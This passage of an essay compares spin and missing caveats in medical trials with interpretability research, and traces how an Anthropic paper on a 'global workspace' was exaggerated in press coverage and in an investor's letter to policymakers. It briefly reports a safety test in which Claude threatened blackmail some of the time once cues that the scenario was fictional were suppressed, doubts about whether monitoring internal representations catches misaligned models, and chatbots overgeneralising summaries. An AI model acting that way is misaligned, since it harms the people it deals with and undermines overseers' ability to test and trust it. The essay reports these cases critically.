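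*SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using 44,946 papers from four machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 23%. At NeurIPS they fell by 31%. Assertive words such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove" hardly changed, at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

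The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so there was about one hedge for every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one for every four afterwards. Assertive words outnumbered hedges five to one in the first period and six to one in the second. The low initial rate of hedging is more striking than its fall. The rates aren't comparable with those from *Science*, which come from full articles and a longer list of words.

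A low rate of hedging isn't necessarily bad. "The probe was right 85% of the time on a balanced test set" needs no hedge, and many hedges in abstracts, such as "language models may produce false statements", don't limit the paper's own claims. To find out whether authors hide the weaknesses of their results, someone has to compare the wording with the results, as medical researchers have done many times.

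### Spin in clinical trials

Spin is easiest to identify in clinical trials because researchers are supposed to choose in advance the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked, such as survival after one year. If the difference between the groups on this primary outcome is not statistically significant, chance could plausibly explain it, and a reader can check whether the authors acknowledge this.

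In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues checked trial reports for spin. From 616 reports published in December 2006, they selected the 72 with a clear primary outcome and a non-significant result. Two readers assessed each report using a standard form. They recorded spin, regardless of motive, wherever a report still presented the treatment as beneficial or distracted attention from the non-significant result. metaresearch.nl's *A Brief Overview of Spin* notes that spin in science, unlike spin in politics, need not be a conscious decision.

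| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract: results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract: conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text: results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text: discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was most common where authors interpreted their results, and slightly more common in abstracts than in the matching parts of the main text. These rates don't apply to trials in general, because Boutron and colleagues chose only trials whose primary outcomes were not statistically significant.

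Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017), in *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, examined 60 psychiatry trials from 2014 whose abstracts concluded that a treatment worked. Assessors classified each conclusion without reading the full text, and classified the primary outcomes separately. An abstract that claimed plain superiority, for example, counted as overstated unless every primary outcome was significant. Twenty of the 60 abstracts (33%) overstated their results, though Stavrova and colleagues cite the figure as 30%. Nine of those 20 trials had no significant primary outcome.

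Some of those abstracts included caveats, such as a non-significant result or a need for replication, and then called the treatment promising. Shinohara and colleagues also criticize phrases such as "may be effective" because readers will interpret them differently. Their own assessors had this difficulty, agreeing only moderately on what the abstracts claimed (kappa 0.62, compared with 0.83 for what the trials found). Joshi and colleagues found the same difference when they had language models grade interpretability claims.

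*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin. The share of trials with spin ranged from about 10% to 100%, depending on which trials the researchers chose and what they counted as spin. Rates still vary widely in more recent work. *Spin in dental publications*, a 2024 review, lists rates from 30% to 86%, while *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of 71 blood cancer trials, mostly optimistic words such as "encouraging" for results that were not significant. Spin is clearly common in medicine, but none of these percentages is a sound estimate of how common it is in interpretability research.

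### Is the body more careful than the abstract?

Spin in medical papers appears in the main text as well as the abstract. In Chiu and colleagues' review, the median rate of spin in trials was 57% for both. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that overstated verbs are about as common in the body of interpretability papers as in their abstracts.

Main texts are more likely than abstracts to include a caveat next to the spin. Several of the reviewed studies graded conclusions on whether the authors admitted the non-significant result, expressed any uncertainty or called for further trials. On average, 30% of abstracts had the worst grade, compared with 22% of main texts. The two figures come from partly different sets of trials, so the gap is only approximate. It could still matter to people who read only the abstract. *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, in The ASCO Post,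 describes an experiment in which spin in abstracts led clinicians to rate a treatment more highly.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) looked for the same pattern outside medicine. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, read thousands of articles from eight journals and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, including one on electronics, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The conclusions sometimes scored even higher than the abstract. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little.

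The model was given the whole article and produced all three ratings in one answer, so the ratings may simply reflect an expectation that discussions are cautious. It would be better to give the model each section separately, with the headings removed. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that the study is about how language models read papers. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what people would conclude.

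### When nobody fixed the outcome in advance

Interpretability papers rarely specify a primary outcome in advance. Researchers try different prompts, layers and components, then decide which results to present. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but it leaves readers with no planned outcome to check the abstract against.

The closest medical parallel is a group of 43 trials in Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013), *“Spin” in wound care research*. These trials tested ulcer treatments without naming a primary outcome. The typical report gave nine outcomes in the main text and three in the abstract. At least one non-significant result appeared in 74% of main texts but only 28% of abstracts, and 86% of abstracts claimed that the treatment helped.

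Chance could explain the gap between those two percentages, because an abstract that reports only a third of the outcomes will sometimes omit the non-significant ones. If each of those main texts had one non-significant result among its nine outcomes, picking three outcomes at random would leave it in about 25% of all the abstracts, close to what Lockyer and colleagues found. If each had three, at least one would appear in about 56%, and authors must have favored significant results. The comparison therefore suggests selective reporting, but we would need the number of non-significant results per paper to settle it.

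Lockyer and colleagues also list the forms of spin that Boutron's team looked for. Several have close counterparts in interpretability.

| Spin in a trial report | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Emphasising a subgroup of patients who improved | Showing the prompts on which an explanation worked |
| Comparing patients only with their own earlier condition | Giving a score without a baseline |
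| Emphasising a secondary outcome | Reporting how well a dictionary rebuilds activations when the question was whether its entries are meaningful |
| Treating a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence | Concluding that a component plays no role because disabling it changed nothing |

Spin also occurs in exploratory work. A pilot trial is supposed to test whether a larger trial is practical, not whether the treatment works. But *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) found that 82% of 147 such trials in hip and knee surgery emphasised effectiveness or potential benefits instead. An interpretability team does something similar if it studies a tiny model on an artificial task and writes the abstract as if it had explained large language models.

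### Selected examples

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) consists mainly of case studies of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does on particular prompts, such as planning a rhyme. The researchers write that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, a team that tries forty prompts can publish ten good explanations, and a reader who sees only those ten might think the method nearly always works.

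Lindsey and colleagues give their success rate in the introduction, where they also explain that their examples are success cases and that even these show only a small part of what the model does. The one-sentence summary above the introduction names the model and the method without claiming any success. The success rate is a good, well-placed caveat. It is imprecise, because "satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement and the rate depends on which prompts they chose, but it is much more useful than hedging with "may".

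Researchers can select pictures too. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues published an influential article on feature visualisation, a technique that generates images to show what a component of an image classifier responds to. The images at the top of the article are easy to describe, but typical images from the deep layers of such networks are much less clear. Papers often open with their best example to give readers an intuition, which is fine if a random sample soon follows.

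A missing caveat about a finding's scope can be hard to notice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John were out shopping, and John handed the milk to", a task called indirect object identification. According to the paper, the model finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that's left, "Mary". But suppose Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone. Bob's and Charlie's names each occur twice, so the rule gives "Alice". The model correctly answers "Charlie", so it must be doing something else in that sentence.

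That paper's abstract does include the caveat that the tests "point to remaining gaps in our understanding". This is better than nothing, but a reader couldn't guess from it that the explanation fails on ordinary sentences with a third name.

### Missing baselines

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing what a simpler or meaningless method would have scored. Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualisation in 2020 by asking people to predict which images would activate a component. People did better after seeing real images that activated it strongly than after seeing the images generated by feature visualisation. The generated images might still add something to the real ones, but a paper that tested only them would have made them look more useful than they are.

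A random network is a more revealing baseline because it has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. To show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, researchers commonly use an automatic test of how well descriptions written by people or models fit its dictionary entries. The entries from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. Some of the random models' score may be legitimate, since even a random network passes on information about which word it received. But the score can't be evidence that training created the features.

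When an abstract reports that a circuit reproduces most of a model's behaviour, readers also need to know how well the same search did on a model with random weights. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network with random weights can be made to perform a task just by removing the connections that don't help. A search that keeps whatever helps performance may therefore produce a working circuit even where no mechanism existed beforehand.

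None of this shows how often interpretability abstracts leave out such information. Nobody seems to have run a study of interpretability like the one Shinohara and colleagues ran in psychiatry, where one team classified the abstracts and another classified the results. Interpretability papers lack primary outcomes, which makes such a study harder but not impossible. One team could record whether each paper gives a success rate, how the authors chose their examples and which baselines they ran, and the other could check which of these facts appear in the abstract.

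### An abstract beside its own discussion

One claim changes between sections of Jang and colleagues' paper on machine learning abstracts. In the abstract, they write that the changes in wording suggest that "LLM-assisted writing produces more confident yet homogenized prose" (an LLM is a large language model). In the introduction, they drop "suggest" and call the same result the first large-scale evidence of this. In the discussion, they say only that the pattern is consistent with LLMs removing caution "rather than adding confidence".

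The limitations section is more careful still, acknowledging that ChatGPT's release is a crude dividing line, because researchers adopted such tools gradually, and that the analysis does not adjust for topic or length. The missing adjustment for length matters because the full papers became 48% longer between the two periods.

The most important limit, which they never state plainly, is that they compared two periods without identifying which authors had used an LLM. Hedging in *Science* had been falling since 1997, long before LLMs were available, and a similar trend in machine learning would explain some of the drop. They argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. But researchers could easily start avoiding "may" without using "prove" more often.

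The paper's abstract also mentions shifts of "up to 10×" in formulaic phrases. That figure comes from the phrase "existing methods often", which went from 10 abstracts to 174, still only 0.6% of the later abstracts. The figure is correct, and a table in the paper gives the counts, but the abstract gives only the largest ratio.

### Are abstracts too short for caveats?

Authors often say that an abstract has no room for limitations. They have a point, since machine learning papers grew from about 9,400 to 13,900 words between Jang and colleagues' two periods, while abstracts stayed at 177. NeurIPS also asks authors, in the checklist reproduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), to state important assumptions and limitations in the "abstract and/or introduction", so they can leave them out of the abstract.

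The excuse is easy to test by rewriting a sentence without making it longer. Jang and colleagues end their sentence about hedging with these ten words:

> suggesting that LLM-assisted writing produces more confident yet homogenized prose

Ten other words would have kept the hypothesis and added the limit:

> perhaps because of LLM assistance, which we did not measure

The same thing works for an interpretability paper. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for this, in thirteen words:

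> how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task called indirect object identification (IOI)

They could have used the same number to describe what they tested:

> how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in template sentences with two names

The second version omits the task's name, which other researchers later used, but a reader would no longer expect the explanation to cover Charlie's roller skates.

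An abstract doesn't have room for every caveat, and most belong in the body of the paper. It should include the one that would most change a reader's conclusion, which for the plural-noun probe is the 80% control score. Leaving that out saves a few words, but it also makes the result sound better, which may be the stronger reason for the omission. Stavrova and colleagues mention a suggestion that authors cut hedges partly to appeal to editors and reviewers. If so, a longer word limit wouldn't help much, because authors could fill the extra space with more results.

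## How journalists and policymakers repeat strong wording

Most people learn about research from news stories, briefings or chatbot summaries and never open the paper, so a limitation that authors leave out of their abstract is unlikely to reach the public. The best evidence on exaggerated coverage comes from health research. It suggests that much of the exaggeration starts in press releases that researchers have usually approved, although scientists often blame journalists for it.

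### Health news and its press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the original papers. They checked whether the releases and stories gave stronger advice than the papers, made stronger causal claims (such as "wine increases the risk" when the paper reports only a correlation) or made claims about people when the researchers had studied animals or cells.

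About 40% of the relevant press releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims and 36% exaggerated what the research showed about humans. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate if the press release had. The same group later repeated the study with university press releases from 2014 and 2015. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

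| Exaggeration | Universities, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 | Journals, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% and 17% | 49% and 60% | 46% and 25% |
| Causes | 81% and 18% | 82% and 16% | 80% and 26% |
| Humans | 86% and 10% | 72% and 9% | Too few cases |

The 2014 paper summarises its results as odds ratios of 6.5 for advice, 20 for causal claims and 56 for claims about humans. These are easy to misread as how many times more likely a story was to exaggerate after an exaggerated press release. For causal claims, 81% of stories exaggerated when the release did and 18% when it did not, so exaggeration was 4.5 times as likely. The odds ratio is about 20 because it divides odds of 81 to 19 by odds of 18 to 82. For claims about humans, exaggeration was about nine times as likely.

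Journalists also exaggerated on their own. Applying the percentages for causal claims to the number of stories in each group gives about 105 inflated stories, 75 of which followed an inflated release. At the 18% rate, journalists would have inflated about 17 of those 75 anyway. If the association is causal, the press releases therefore account for a little over half of the inflated stories.

The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news disappeared in the second university study. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* suggests that its definition of exaggerated advice may be the reason. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist adds that readers shouldn't eat too much of it, the coding counts this sensible warning as exaggerated advice. The results for causal claims and claims about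 humans are more reliable, since they held up in a new sample.

Some exaggeration starts earlier, in the paper. Sumner and colleagues cite a study that compared 70 press releases on clinical trials with the papers' abstracts and 41 news stories. Only four cases had spin in the news but not in the abstract. The abstract may therefore be a better place to prevent exaggeration than the press release.

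### Do caveats cost coverage?

In 2014, Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely than others to get news coverage. Among releases with exaggerated advice, 59% got at least one news story, compared with 52% of those without it. The figures were 57% and 50% for exaggerated causal claims, and 50% and 43% for exaggerated claims about humans. Press officers might still exaggerate because they worry that a cautious release may attract no journalists.

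This is a weaker reason not to exaggerate than the researchers suggest. All three differences favour exaggeration by about seven points, and the three in the second university study favour it by between one and 12 points. Each difference is compatible with chance, and the comparisons overlap because one release can exaggerate in several ways. A Dutch study of 129 university releases found that journalists were 1.5 times as likely to pick up the exaggerated ones, though the confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 2.04. Among the journal releases, exaggerated advice was associated with less coverage (34% against 53%) and exaggerated causal claims with more (66% against 49%). At most, the data can rule out a very large benefit from exaggeration.

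These comparisons also involve different pieces of research, and a dramatic finding might tempt the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate independently. It might also attract coverage however anyone words it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to separate wording from content with a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health press releases just before publication, and they randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested causal wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding an explicit statement, for example that an observational study can't show that wine caused the cancers. The third group got both suggestions. For the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

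The press offices could refuse the suggested wording, and they often did. Many had also started writing more carefully before the trial changed anything. In the final press releases, 91% of the main claims about observational research were suitably cautious in the groups that received wording suggestions, compared with 82% in the others. This difference was so small that any effect on the news was hard to detect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories from the groups with suggestions and 52% of stories from the others, a small but significant gain. The main claims in the stories didn't differ significantly between the groups.

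Adams and colleagues also compared the releases as the press offices issued them, regardless of the random assignment. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. A statement about causality appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one, and in under 1% when it didn't. These differences are much larger, but they are again correlations.

We can check the correlation for caveats against the randomised data. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a causality statement from 17% to 40%, and the share of stories with one from 10% to 15%. The 23-point increase in releases therefore produced a five-point increase in stories, about a fifth as much, which is close to the 20% from the correlational comparison. The randomised difference wasn't statistically significant, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, it's reasonable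 to believe that journalists repeat about a fifth of the caveats they receive and almost never add their own.

The same calculation is less reassuring about whether caveats reduce news coverage. Of the releases in the groups that received caveat suggestions, 53% got coverage, compared with 56% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. But if it were real, and came entirely from the 23-point increase in caveats, adding a caveat would lower a release's chance of coverage by about 13 points. In the correlational comparison, releases with a caveat were covered more often than those without (66% against 52%), perhaps because important studies attract both careful press officers and more journalists. Earlier data are mixed too. In 2014, Sumner and colleagues found more coverage for releases with causal caveats (69% against 51%), but in the combined data from universities and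 journals, releases with caveats about advice got slightly less (48% against 56%).

Nobody has shown that caveats reduce coverage. A large loss looks unlikely, though a moderate one is possible, and press offices seem willing to take that risk. In the trial, over 30% of draft releases on observational studies already contained an explicit caveat about causation, up from under 10% in 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a decline in exaggerated causal claims after the first study.

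All of this research concerns health. In interpretability, the same company often does the research, publishes the paper and writes the announcement.

### From the workspace paper to the headlines

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on 6 July 2026, along with a blog post, a video, posts on X and invited commentaries. The paper is about the J-space, a set of word-linked directions in Claude's activations. The strong wording starts with "global workspace" in the paper's title and gets stronger in the company's own summary. The paper's introduction describes a "privileged set of internal representations". In the blog post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic calls this a "privileged mental workspace" and says the findings have changed its understanding of "how Claude's mind works".

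Anthropic is careful about consciousness in the post. Well before the end, it writes that none of the results show whether Claude "feels anything at all", and a long closing section distinguishes having experiences from being able to report and use information. The post also lists differences between Claude and the brain, and notes that the J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

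Anthropic notes in the post that Claude may not have feelings, but is less careful about how often the experiments worked. To show that many tasks draw on one shared representation, it describes only the swap of "France" for "China", which changed all four answers. It doesn't mention that most such swaps in the paper failed, with 76 out of 192 succeeding at normal strength.

News coverage began the same day, and much of the vocabulary that critics objected to came directly from Anthropic. The quotation marks in the Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* suggest distance, but Anthropic had used no quotation marks when it wrote that it could read some of the model's "hidden thoughts". The first half of the Tom's Guide headline *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* comes from Anthropic's video. Tahir (2026) uses another of Anthropic's words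 in a Pakistani newspaper story, *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*. VentureBeat's article reached more readers through the discussion site Slashdot, where oumuamua quoted and summarised it in *A Silent Workspace In Claude Mirrors Key Features of Human Consciousness*.

| Outlet | Strong words from Anthropic | Strong words added |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "in its head"; "thinking, but not telling us" | "carved out its own space to ponder"; "surprisingly human-like" |
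| Tom's Hardware | "thoughts"; "global workspace" | "mirrors some of the internal processing of human consciousness" |
| Tom's Guide | "emerged on its own" | "has created its own brain space" |
| Tahir | "mind"; "mental workspace" | "fundamentally shifted their understanding" |
| VentureBeat, as quoted by oumuamua | "If the mind is an ocean" | "unsettlingly like the one we use to think" |

Most of the additions differ only slightly from the original wording. Anthropic wrote that the findings "changed" its understanding, and Tahir added "fundamentally". The company did use the verb "mirrors", but conditionally, in a sentence about what neuroscientists could learn "to the extent that the J-space mirrors our own mechanisms of conscious access". Without the condition, and with "conscious access" shortened to "consciousness", the claim becomes much stronger. Similarly, Anthropic wrote that later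 training "seems to install a kind of self-monitoring", but oumuamua's summary on Slashdot omits "seems to" and says the training "installs" it.

The largest exaggeration was in a Chinese headline, iFeng's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026), which says that Anthropic has found that Claude "grew" consciousness and that a Google DeepMind scientist approves. Anthropic did not claim this. The scientist is Neel Nanda, who praised the paper in a commentary but, in a passage that a Slashdot reader quoted, declined to give a strong opinion on whether the J-space really resembles a global workspace. The article is more accurate than its headline and describes the J-space mainly by its functions.

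### Which caveats survived

Journalists generally kept the caveat about experience. Axios wrote immediately after its opening paragraph that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". It also noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, which helps readers see why the question arises. Wallstreetcn's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, whose headline says that a patch of "consciousness" has grown in Claude's brain, made the caveat stronger. The summary under the headline says Anthropic stressed that real consciousness in AI is still very far off, but the company had said only that its experiments don't settle the question.

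Some reporters criticised the framing. Mike Pearl (2026) wrote in Gizmodo on the evening of the announcement, in *Anthropic Releases Paper About Claude's Mental 'Workspace.' Don't Read It Uncritically*, that the materials hint at consciousness "perhaps a bit hastily". Tom's Hardware accused Anthropic of adding marketing language to a useful discovery. It also reported two limits that matter for safety: many responses bypass the J-space, and the researchers are not comfortable claiming that monitoring it would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

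The Huxiu essay *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) argues that Anthropic stated its caveats but used the paper's title, the theory and comparisons with people to create an impression of an inner life, because a model with an inner life stands out from its competitors. It also complains that this story drew attention away from the more important result, from a safety test in which Claude refrained from blackmailing an executive at a fictional company. While Claude read the scenario, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional".

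The essay makes a good point about emphasis but overstates that result. Anthropic wrote that after researchers suppressed those words, the model "did threaten blackmail some of the time". Huxiu's summary has Claude making the threat, without the qualifier "some of the time". Tom's Hardware wrote that Claude became "much more likely to fall for blackmail", which also confuses the blackmailer with the victim. Both articles make these errors while criticising Anthropic for exaggerating about minds.

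Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article on IBM's website, makes the same oversight. Bergmann notes that both admirers and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious, when it had only drawn an analogy with one theory of conscious thought. But according to the line under the headline, the research lets us understand how language models "think" and "when we can trust them". The second claim would matter far more to a company deciding whether to use a model, and it conflicts with the researchers' own statement about monitoring.

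Writers were careful about consciousness because people argued about it. Success rates and the limits of monitoring got less attention, although a regulator would need them more. This pattern comes from a handful of articles about one paper, and nobody coded them systematically, the way Sumner's group coded health news, so the pattern is worth checking in a larger sample.

Reporting that stresses how little researchers know can also use mental terms. In *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* feature published earlier in 2026, Lewis-Kraus described a language model as "nothing more than a monumental pile of small numbers", and the full headline adds that Anthropic doesn't know what Claude is either. Yet the line below the headline refers to the system's "mind", its "neurons" and sessions on "the therapy couch". Readers are unlikely to conclude that researchers have explained Claude, because the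 headline emphasizes the uncertainty. The mental terms are therefore less misleading than they would be in an article whose main point is that someone can now read the model's thoughts.

The effect of a more cautious title is harder to judge. If Anthropic had called the paper "Language models keep intermediate results in a shared store", iFeng could hardly have run the same headline, but fewer outlets might have covered it. The health trial gives only a rough idea of how much coverage would be lost, since the researchers changed causal claims and caveats, not a story's central metaphor.

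### "Resolved"

An overclaim can also reach governments. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argued against rules that might restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. One reason for caution about such models is that they are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. In a letter to President Joe Biden and in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the firm wrote, without naming a study, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

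No research at the time came close to supporting the word "resolved". The 2022 circuit analysis of GPT-2 small covered one task. In October 2023, Anthropic announced that a sparse autoencoder had extracted interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Even in 2025, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nanda and other interpretability researchers publicly corrected the firm, and some supporters of the letter later conceded that the sentence was wrong.

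Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who has often criticised the field's standards of evidence, argued in 2024 that publicity for interpretability research had helped produce this belief. Laboratories announce their successes with confident language and attractive examples, while the failures appear only in the body of long papers. People outside the field then conclude that researchers can already see inside the models, which opponents of regulation can use as an argument. On this view, researchers bear some responsibility even if every sentence they published was defensible.

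In its October 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". A specialist would read this as an optimistic forecast about work that had barely begun on large models, but an investor might well conclude that the hard part was over.

Defenders of the researchers reply that the firm misrepresented them. The researchers had repeatedly said that the problem was unsolved, and even the phrase "engineering rather than science" describes an obstacle that remains. The firm also had a financial interest in the conclusion. If it would have made the claim whatever researchers wrote, more modest announcements would have made no difference.

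The two explanations are compatible, since a firm looking for a convenient argument can find one in other people's publicity. They differ over what would have happened without the publicity, which the public record doesn't settle. Drafts and emails would be the most direct evidence. Casper's account would be much stronger if they showed that the person who wrote the sentence was working from a laboratory's announcement or a news story about one. The reply would be much stronger if they showed that the firm kept the claim after a colleague or adviser warned that it was false. The later concessions don't help much, because people can admit an error without revealing where it came from.

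Casper's broader claim doesn't depend on this one firm. Researchers could test it by showing policy staff with no stake in the matter either the original 2023 announcements or toned-down versions reporting the same results, then asking whether scientists can now explain how large language models reach their answers. If many more people said yes after reading the originals, the publicity would be creating the false belief in readers who have no reason to want it. If the two groups answered alike, the firm's motives would look like the better explanation. Until someone runs a test like this, the statement is good evidence that overclaims about interpretability can reach lawmakers, but only weak evidence of who started them.

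### Chatbots as intermediaries

Legislators' staff, journalists and investors can now ask a chatbot to summarise a paper instead of relying on a press officer, but the summary may still exaggerate. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected ten language models' summaries of scientific texts, 4,900 in all, and checked whether each summary's conclusions were broader than the original's.

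The researchers looked for changes that are easy to miss. A model might drop the number or type of people in a study, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general. It might change a finding from the past tense to the present, turning "the treatment was effective" into "the treatment is effective". Or it might turn a description into a recommendation. The first two changes also turn an interpretability result like "a probe predicted grammatical number in our test sentences" into "language models encode grammatical number".

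Even when prompted for accuracy, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude models did best. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralised conclusions nearly twice as likely, compared with simply asking for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts who had summarised the same research, and report that the models were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, so it needs the same correction as the odds ratios for health news. If the experts had overgeneralised in 30% of their summaries, the models would have done so in about 68%, a little over twice as often.

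A broader conclusion can be correct. A doctor who knows of ten other trials of a drug may be right to write that it "is effective" when describing an eleventh. But a chatbot user who asks what a paper found is asking only about that paper, and a broader answer doesn't show which claims come from the paper and which are the chatbot's extrapolation.

The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume the problem will go away on its own. But all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since replaced them, so the rates may no longer apply. The study also used scientific and medical texts rather than papers about neural networks.

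The workspace paper would make a good test for current models. Researchers could ask several of them for a one-paragraph summary, once from the full paper and once from the company's blog post, and record whether each summary mentions that only 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded. The blog post omits that figure and reports only the swap from France to China, so the summaries of the full paper would show whether models make the same omission when they have the figure.

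## Whether muted wording changes readers' trust

Exaggerated wording matters mainly if it changes what readers think or do. Researchers test this by giving randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same finding and comparing their answers. Such experiments are much rarer than counts of promotional words. Of the 35 reports on spin that Chiu and colleagues reviewed in 2017, only two examined its effect on readers. Most later experiments also concern medicine. Two used material about AI, but none tested an interpretability finding.

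### Trust, belief, importance and action

Suppose a policy adviser reads that a laboratory has built a probe that detects deception in a language model. The adviser judges whether the researchers are honest and competent (trust in the authors), whether the probe really detects deception (belief in the claim), how important such a probe would be if it worked, and whether to recommend relying on it.

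If researchers admit that their probe fails on long conversations, a reader may trust them more but have less confidence in the probe. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found a similar split in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. They gave people in Britain either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. Readers rated the balanced message as more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one voted more in favour of new nuclear plants.

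Scientific writing should aim for calibration, which means that readers' belief in a claim follows the strength of the evidence. Among claims that well-calibrated readers consider 70% likely, about 70% are true. Increasing trust is a worse goal because people can trust a careless author. Muted wording doesn't improve calibration if it only makes readers doubt everything a little more, since doubting a well-supported finding is also a mistake. To distinguish better calibration from general scepticism, researchers have to test how readers respond to strong findings as well as weak ones, and very few have done so.

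### Doctors and students reading abstracts

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects readers. They chose published cancer trials that had no significant main result but had spin in the abstract's conclusion, and rewrote the abstracts without the spin. They then gave 150 clinicians with research experience an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one.

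The clinicians rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The ASCO Post gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Spin also lowered the clinicians' rating of the trial's rigour from 5.1 to 4.5 and made them more interested in reading the full article, but it had no significant effect on how important they thought the study was. If the researchers had asked only about rigour, they might have concluded that spin backfires, even though it made the clinicians more hopeful about the treatment.

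The effect on belief was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and even the clinicians who read spin were sceptical on average. Two later studies found effects in the same direction. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) reports that physiotherapists had moderately more confidence in a treatment after reading an abstract with spin, and that most of them didn't notice the spin. In *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026), 190 clinicians and researchers read about treatments for depression. Spin raised their rating of the treatment by an estimated 0.53 points, but the interval just included zero, and the Bayes factor of 1.8 was too weak to establish whether spin had an effect.

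Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, changed less of the text. They gave 567 Japanese primary care doctors the abstract of a psychiatric trial with either an overstated or a corrected conclusion. Both versions reported the main results in full. The doctors rated the treatment's benefit at 4.1 with the overstatement and 4.2 without it. The confidence interval puts any increase from the overstatement at 0.3 points at most, less than half the effect in the cancer study. But the doctors noticed the mismatch, rating the overstated conclusions about one point less valid. Over 60% of them said they relied mainly on the results section.

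Some of the overstatements were very mild, however. One of the five conclusions reported "strong evidence" that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms, and then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep and mood. Another stated that the treatment had not improved symptoms of depression. Few doctors would have concluded from either that the treatment had met its main aim. The study therefore supports only the narrow claim that a slightly overstated conclusion has little effect on doctors' beliefs when the disappointing result is in the same abstract.

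By that standard, an interpretability abstract that calls the plural-noun probe's 85% score "remarkable" might do experienced readers little harm if it also reports the 80% control score. The experiment doesn't show that the same is true of an abstract that omits the control.

### When the result varies too

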